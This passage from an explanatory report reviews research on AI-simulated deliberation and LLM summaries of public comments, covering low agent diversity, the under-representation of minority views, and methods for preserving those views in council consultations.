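| Diversity after discussion | 6.8 | 17.6 |

The agents discussed the topics about as politely and reasonably as people do, by this measure, but they had little to disagree about. In the transcripts they praised one another's contributions and developed different parts of the same position. Their gain in the index was largest, at about 0.24, for a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It was negative for Swiss health care and for begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, where values matter more. An official who judged a simulated debate about the shelter by its tone would miss these problems.

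The overall gain is uncertain because its 95 per cent interval, from −0.004 to 0.076, includes zero. The human interval runs from 0.026 to 0.196. People probably gained more, but the intervals overlap, and the experiment doesn't establish how much more.

The design also made the agents more alike than they had to be. In most groups, all five were copies of one model with identical instructions, and Flechtner set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all random variation. Five such copies should answer a survey almost identically, whatever range of opinion the model could express if asked. The set-up therefore partly explains their low starting diversity. Agents that start out nearly identical can hardly move closer together, so the set-up also partly explains the slight rise in diversity after discussion, which Flechtner treats as a reversal of what happens among people. The agents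 may also start with a high index, which leaves less room for it to rise. Groups that mixed models from different developers started with a diversity of about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

Flechtner tested this objection in a 60-run pilot with three topics and two models. He sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their opinions, had a model write a profile of each cluster's most distinctive views, and gave each agent one profile. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. Its estimated change of −0.058 could easily be chance. The agents' agreement about considerations rose by 0.066, while their agreement about policies did not change. Among people, agreement had risen more on policies than on considerations. The agents may have been adjusting their reasons to fit their conclusions.

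The pilot is too small to settle the matter. Its agents were also told to "adopt this viewpoint consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions". An agent that obeyed would not change its mind, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that it could not. The profiles were also extreme. On one topic, three of the five personas came from clusters of only one or two people, which together included five of the 29 assembly members. A fairer test would use agents built from individual interviews, like those of Park and colleagues, and leave them free to be persuaded.

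Flechtner also reports a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that compared 54 models with 526 people after real deliberations in 24 cases. People averaged 0.34 on the index and models averaged 0.18, but more than half of the models did about as well as people on average.

Based on these results, if the council sets up a debate in the easiest way, with one model and a few lines of instruction, it should expect a courteous discussion with much less disagreement than exists in the town. This counts against using such a debate in place of residents. It counts less strongly against using digital representatives trained on individuals' own writing, because Flechtner did not test them.

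### What a summary can lose

Most councils will want a summary of residents' comments before they want a simulation. Suppose the travelling woman writes to complain about being moved on and being called homeless. A summary can omit her complaint or attribute a view to her that she didn't express, such as that travellers want more beds. It can also restate her complaint in the majority's terms, as "some homeless residents feel unwelcome". This last version includes her and is partly true, but it uses the label she objected to.

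Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested machine summaries in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five models summarize them in batches. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and judged how well a summary represented it. Zhu and colleagues trained a scoring program on these judgements and used it to compare 18 models. Scores improved as the models received more comments, up to about a hundred, and then levelled off.

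To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways. Some respondents said their opinion differed from most Americans', and a program picked out opinions that were unusual compared with others on the same side or topic. The two sets hardly overlapped.

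| Question | Shortfall for self-described minorities | Shortfall for unusual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| AI and daily life | About 0.02 | 0.04 |

These differences are on a scale from 0 to 1. On the five-point scale people used to rate the summaries, 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point and 0.02 is about a sixth. When Zhu and colleagues picked opinions at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so comparing a small group with a large one does not explain the shortfall.

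The gap in scores between minority and majority views is consistent but modest, and some of it may come from the scoring program rather than the summaries. The program's scores correlate only moderately with human judgments, at about 0.48, and it might score unusual opinions lower because its training data contained few like them. Many self-described minorities also wrote vaguely, saying for example that they needed more data before deciding, and a vague opinion is hard for any summary to capture. Whether the gap is unfair also depends on what fairness requires. A summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would say little about a rare one, and the program would give that summary a lower score.

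Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) separate omission from misattribution in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. They had five models summarize 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model then reconstructed what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared this with the original speech. A summary has omitted material if much of the speech is missing from the reconstruction, and misattributed material if the reconstruction contains things the speaker never said.

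The models did worse at representing speakers of languages with less text online, even when working from official English translations. Most of the models also represented left-of-centre parties more fully, mainly because they omitted less of what those parties' members said. The smaller models left out many people who spoke in the middle of a debate.

Restatement is much harder to detect this way. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate their score with an invented debate about buying doughnuts. A faithful summary scored 0.77, one that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.50, and a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.56. Because the score barely separates a fair paraphrase from a reversal, it can't be used to detect whether a paraphrase has replaced someone's concept with a more familiar one.

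| Study | Omitted view | Misattributed view | View restated in the majority's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Only as reduced variety | Yes, but mixed with restatement | Yes, but mixed with misattribution |
| Park and colleagues | Only as reduced variety | Yes, on fixed questions | No |
| Flechtner | Only as reduced variety | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, but mixed with restatement | No | Yes, but mixed with omission |
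| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers could isolate restatement by showing each summary to the people whose comments went into it and asking whether it contained their point and, if so, whether they accepted the wording. Someone who recognized their point but rejected the wording would have found a restatement. The judges in Zhu and colleagues' study came close to doing this, but they rated summaries of other people's opinions.

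### Keeping minority views in

Cunningham and colleagues instructed the model to give all speakers equal attention, but this made no significant difference to its bias against people who spoke in the middle.

Dividing the work into steps was more effective. A model first summarizes each speech separately under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, then combines the entries under each heading, and finally writes the whole summary. This greatly reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, though the gaps between languages and parties remained. A council could easily summarize comments the same way. But the travelling woman's complaint is about how the council has described the issue, and it might not fit under any of the headings.

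*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves less of the decision to the model. It extracts each reviewer's verdict on fixed aspects of a film, such as its plot and pacing, and uses a mathematical rule to find the overall verdict that conflicts least with the reviewers'. A model then puts the result into words. This made weaker models nearly as good as stronger ones at reporting disagreement. But the method protects a minority less than it seems to. Suppose seven critics like the pacing, three dislike it, and the rule adds up the conflicts. A favourable verdict conflicts with three critics and an unfavourable one with seven, so the rule selects the majority's verdict.

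A council could also avoid rewriting and publish a few comments exactly as residents wrote them. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compare ways of choosing them in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. One rule, *justified representation*, comes from the theory of elections. If *k* comments are to represent *n* people, then in any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve of the same comment, at least one person must approve of a comment on the final list. A stricter version also divides people as evenly as possible among the chosen comments, so that a couple of popular ones can't satisfy the rule alone. Hafid and colleagues added a requirement that the comments differ from one another. On data from real online discussions, no method was best at everything, but theirs best balanced proportional representation and diversity when the list was short.

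This keeps the travelling woman's own word for being moved on, provided that the rule selects her comment. With 100 residents and five published comments, the rule guarantees nothing to a group of fewer than 20. If only five residents have been homeless, the council would have to publish 20 comments to guarantee that at least one of the five approved of something on the list. It would have to publish 100 to guarantee the same for a single traveller. The platform that supplied the data also asks each person to vote on only a few comments and uses a model to predict the remaining votes, so the model's predictions partly determine which comments appear.

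The council could set aside some places for comments with little support and let the people who wrote them check the summary before the vote. The travelling woman could then strike out "homeless residents" herself. This wouldn't help someone who had smothered her testimony, because the summary would accurately reflect a comment that left out what mattered most to her.
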